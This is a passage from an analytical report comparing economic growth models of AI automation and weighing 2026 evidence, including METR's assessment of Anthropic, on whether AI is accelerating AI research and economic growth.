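If copying every factory and its machines doubles output, κ is 1, and any r above zero is enough for explosive growth. With Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32, κ only has to exceed 0.68. In this model, the economy-wide evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion by itself.

The second argument needs no new ideas at all. People invest part of output in ordinary capital and in computers that run digital workers, and technology stays the same. Using US figures for capital and the workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of a digital worker is at most

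$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output invested. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing hardware in 2023 and a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, investing 20% of output is enough, which is a normal rate for a rich country.

The required investment rate depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If a digital worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest all of its output. The calculation also assumes that capital wears out much more slowly than 30% a year. If AI hardware loses 20% of its value annually and other capital loses 5%, the required rate rises from 20% to about 30%. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would lower it.

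The third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could briefly push growth above 30% by raising the level of output. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for goods made by other people. They find most of the objections too vague to rule out explosive growth, and estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against placing much confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models far outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

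Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu also worked, built *GATE*, which combines such arguments in one simulation. Its first module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective computing power. The second turns that computing power into automation. Bigger training runs raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and more computing power for running finished models supplies more digital workers. The third module calculates output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

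In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, whereas Jones and Tonetti fix the investment rate. If the planner foresees that AI will soon do most work, investment surges long before output does. Real investors lack such foresight, so an optional module makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which should lower investment. Costs of expanding quickly also slow investment.

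GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios, and its results depend on what the user enters. Some of its simplifications, such as leaving out productivity gains from research unrelated to AI, make its projected growth too slow. Others, such as ignoring shortages of training data, probably make it too fast.

### Where the difference comes from

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | GATE | Erdil and Besiroglu |
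|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.3 between tasks, later 0.2 | Chosen by the user | Hardly matters once AI does all work |
| Speed of automation | Based on US history since 1950, or on the computer industry | Depends on computing power | AI can already replace workers at the start |
| Completeness | 97%, approaching 100%, or 100% | Can reach 100% | All or nearly all tasks |
| Is research automated? | Yes, at the same pace as production | AI software and chips only | Yes in the first argument, not needed in the second |
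| Investment | 20% of output | Responds to expected returns | Fixed share, with 20% enough |
| Land, energy and other fixed factors | None | Optional | Not in the main models, treated as an objection |

Most of the gap comes from the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve plus 1/(1−σ) times the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, 30% growth requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, twelve times the historical pace. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that this has already happened, while Jones and Tonetti assume in their first simulation that it won't happen this century.

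The elasticity matters less for this purpose. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the required pace from 21% to 15%. Jones and Tonetti have reasonable evidence that σ is low. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. The share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power multiplied. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

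Fixed factors such as land and natural resources could slow growth in every column of the table. In Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, these factors could account for up to 32% of output without preventing an explosion, but only if the elasticity of substitution between them and machines is one. At a lower elasticity, growth would eventually depend on how fast people or machines found ways to use less land and energy. Jones and Tonetti's computer-like scenario does not include this limit, so even the slow explosion it predicts may be faster than what would actually happen.

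Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the equations and dispute the pace. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose AI can learn new tasks without a separate invention for each, and robots will match a typical worker around 2030. In the model, once machines do all the work needed for growth, human labour no longer limits output and a low σ between human and machine tasks no longer matters. But the 2030 date extends trends in computer-based tasks to physical ones, and the critique offers little evidence that robots will improve as quickly.

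Coey was responding to the January version, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 than under constant growth. He thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because they differ in how seriously they take weak links. The computer-like scenario partly addresses his objection that AI could change the model's parameters, because its machines improve more than twice as fast as machines have in private business. But it still extrapolates from an industry that people automated one task at a time.

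Jones responds to forecasts of rapid change by pointing out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to transform the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a US government race for them in 2005. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) nonetheless calls a future acceleration distinctly possible. It adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while hastening the harm, because breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can be enough to cause a disaster.

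### What economists and forecasters expect

Most respondents to a large survey expected growth near the slow end of this range. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

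The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, experts expected growth of around 4% a year. If that continued for 25 years, the economy would be 44% larger than if it had grown by 2.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti's computer-like simulation begins with faster growth, about 5% a year including population growth. Under rapid progress, the experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, equivalent to some 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

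These are medians, so they don't show how much probability people gave to much faster growth. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly because they had different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explained relatively little of the disagreement.

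## Whether acceleration can be seen yet

Nobody has yet observed how highly capable AI affects the economy. The start of the feedback loop is easier to observe, because AI companies already use their own systems for research and have started to publish figures.

Those figures bear on four separate questions: how many research tasks AI does, how much faster researchers finish their work, whether overall AI progress has sped up, and whether AI keeps making it faster. A company could use AI for all its programming and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. The pace of progress could also double once and then stay constant.

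### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 73 hours, and the researcher can finish 1.37 times as many projects in the same time. But research also needs computing power. If computing power stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, research effort rises only by a factor of the cube root of 1.37. If λ is 1, AI progress becomes 11% faster.

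| Speed of coding | Projects per researcher | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.06 times |
| 10 times | 1.37 times | 1.11 times |
| Unlimited | 1.43 times | 1.13 times |

The first step of this calculation is the weak-link argument, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives an example from inside the company, where people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

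The calculation doesn't account for changes in which projects researchers do and how they do them. The extra work they take on may be worth less than it looks. In an earlier Anthropic survey, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building convenient dashboards.

Even people close to the data disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up progress. Anthropic observed a gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain about ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that labour would have to be only about five times as fast. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of labour speed, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's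 estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Favaro and Wright published Anthropic's catalogue of 378 categories of research work, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved.

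Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic rated in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none fully autonomously. The growth models assign each task either to people or to machines, so strictly speaking, the automated share in those models would still be zero. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, that outsiders can't check.

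Anthropic's other figures also show AI taking over tasks quickly. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code.

Better evidence comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which Claude has to make the training code of a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. However, the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, and choosing goals is the part of research where Anthropic finds the largest remaining gap.

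Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, then asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session turned out and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the suggestions of Claude models only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore partly reflects how Anthropic picked the cases.

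*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

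OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. It gives no figure for the overall speed-up.

### How much faster people work

The largest figures are staff estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's strongest internal model put the gain at around 12 times on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

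A controlled trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. Its 16 participants were experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected to be 24% faster and still believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster.

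The trial's evidence about speed is now old, because most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. A later study, described in METR's *February 2026 progress report*, pointed towards a speed-up, but by then many developers were unwilling to give up AI for even half of their tasks. Those who still agreed to take part probably gained the least from AI.

The trial is still useful evidence about self-assessment, because the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would reduce the 12-fold gain at Anthropic to about eightfold, which is still very large. METR calls the October poll very weak evidence for other reasons. Staff answered it with little effort, and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already asked for larger samples and more precise questions,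 and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### Has AI progress sped up?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks examining training data, computing power and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

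According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra pace, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by 1.6. That 1.6-fold speedup requires labour to be three times as fast by Redwood's conversion and about 13 times as fast by Anthropic's. The 13-fold figure is close to what staff reported in October, so if they exaggerated, as seems likely, productivity gains probably matter more for progress than Anthropic assumed.

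METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change, because growth in training compute had not sped up. Computing power and staff can keep growing and contributing to progress without accelerating it. But training is only one use of computing power, and the figures needed to separate the effects of experiments, agents and new staff are not public.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and it has an interest in both high and low estimates of its pace. Rapid progress may attract investors, but the company treats a doubling of the pace as the point where self-improving AI may become a safety problem. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic said it had not reached that point, though with less confidence than before. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's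 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

The result also depends on the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. That explanation is much less plausible when newer internal models are included. METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also cautions that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

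### Other trends in capability

There was an acceleration before Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024.

| Measure | Increase in pace | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score of any model | 90% | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | 40% | October 2024 |
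| Anthropic's version of the index | 90% | October 2025 |

AI can't have contributed much to the changes in 2024, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code until early 2025. Epoch AI points instead to the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. New methods like these can speed up progress for several years even if AI does nothing to accelerate research.

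Acceleration can also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about 3.3-fold on METR's original trend. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the computing budget and companies could no longer scale up that training so quickly.

Time horizon estimates are now too imprecise to show whether progress is accelerating. Understanding AI reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Data on software efficiency are no better for detecting a change in pace, because estimates of its growth differ tenfold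 between sources, according to Tadepalli.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz sees little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and rapid improvement since GPT-5.3.

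On this measure, OpenAI's progress stalled while Epoch AI's index sped up. Both can be true because perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and the gains from reasoning models came later in training. The scores may also not be fully comparable, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The recent improvement fits METR's finding that something changed after 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to AI.

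### Why this cannot establish a singularity

We take METR's central estimate at face value and assume that Anthropic's pace was 1 in October 2025 and 1.9 in October 2026. We also assume that the index rises with the logarithm of capability, so points per year are a growth rate. At least four simple patterns then fit both observations exactly.

| Pattern | Pace in October 2027 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
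| A single step up | 1.9 | Never |
| The same increase every year | 2.8 | Never |
| The same multiple every year | 3.6 | Never |
| Hyperbola | 19 | Late 2027 |

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the rate rises 1.9-fold in a year, the singularity is 2.1 years away at the start of that year and 1.1 years away at the end. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put the singularity from six months to more than three years after October 2026.

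Another year of data would show whether the pace was heading for 19. It might not distinguish 2.8 from 3.6, because METR's current range is wider than that difference. Even a pace of 19 would not prove that a singularity was coming, because growth could still level off at the limits on training time and experiments. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

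### Signs in the economy

Revenue at AI companies appears to be accelerating too. In Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grows 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting with a tenth of the combined revenue, grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

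The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy as a whole in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His tests rely on the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs. If it is above one, computing takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, computing's share shrinks, as in Baumol's cost disease. Economists can therefore look for the shift in these shares before growth accelerates.

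Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative, including the one for accelerating productivity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be around a century away. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of US business income has fallen since 2000, which also counts against one. But Nordhaus's data come from before companies used language models for research, so they show that ordinary computing had not started an explosion and provide little evidence about automated research.

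A software intelligence explosion could also begin inside a few companies long before it affected these shares. Explosive growth would show up quickly in national productivity figures once it reached the wider economy, but the figures are too noisy to give much warning. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, independently each year. A lasting rise of three points would reach two standard errors, enough to stand out from the noise, after one year, while a rise of half a point would take 36 years. A rise as small as Acemoglu's estimate for AI, less than 0.1 points a year, would take at least 900 years to detect.
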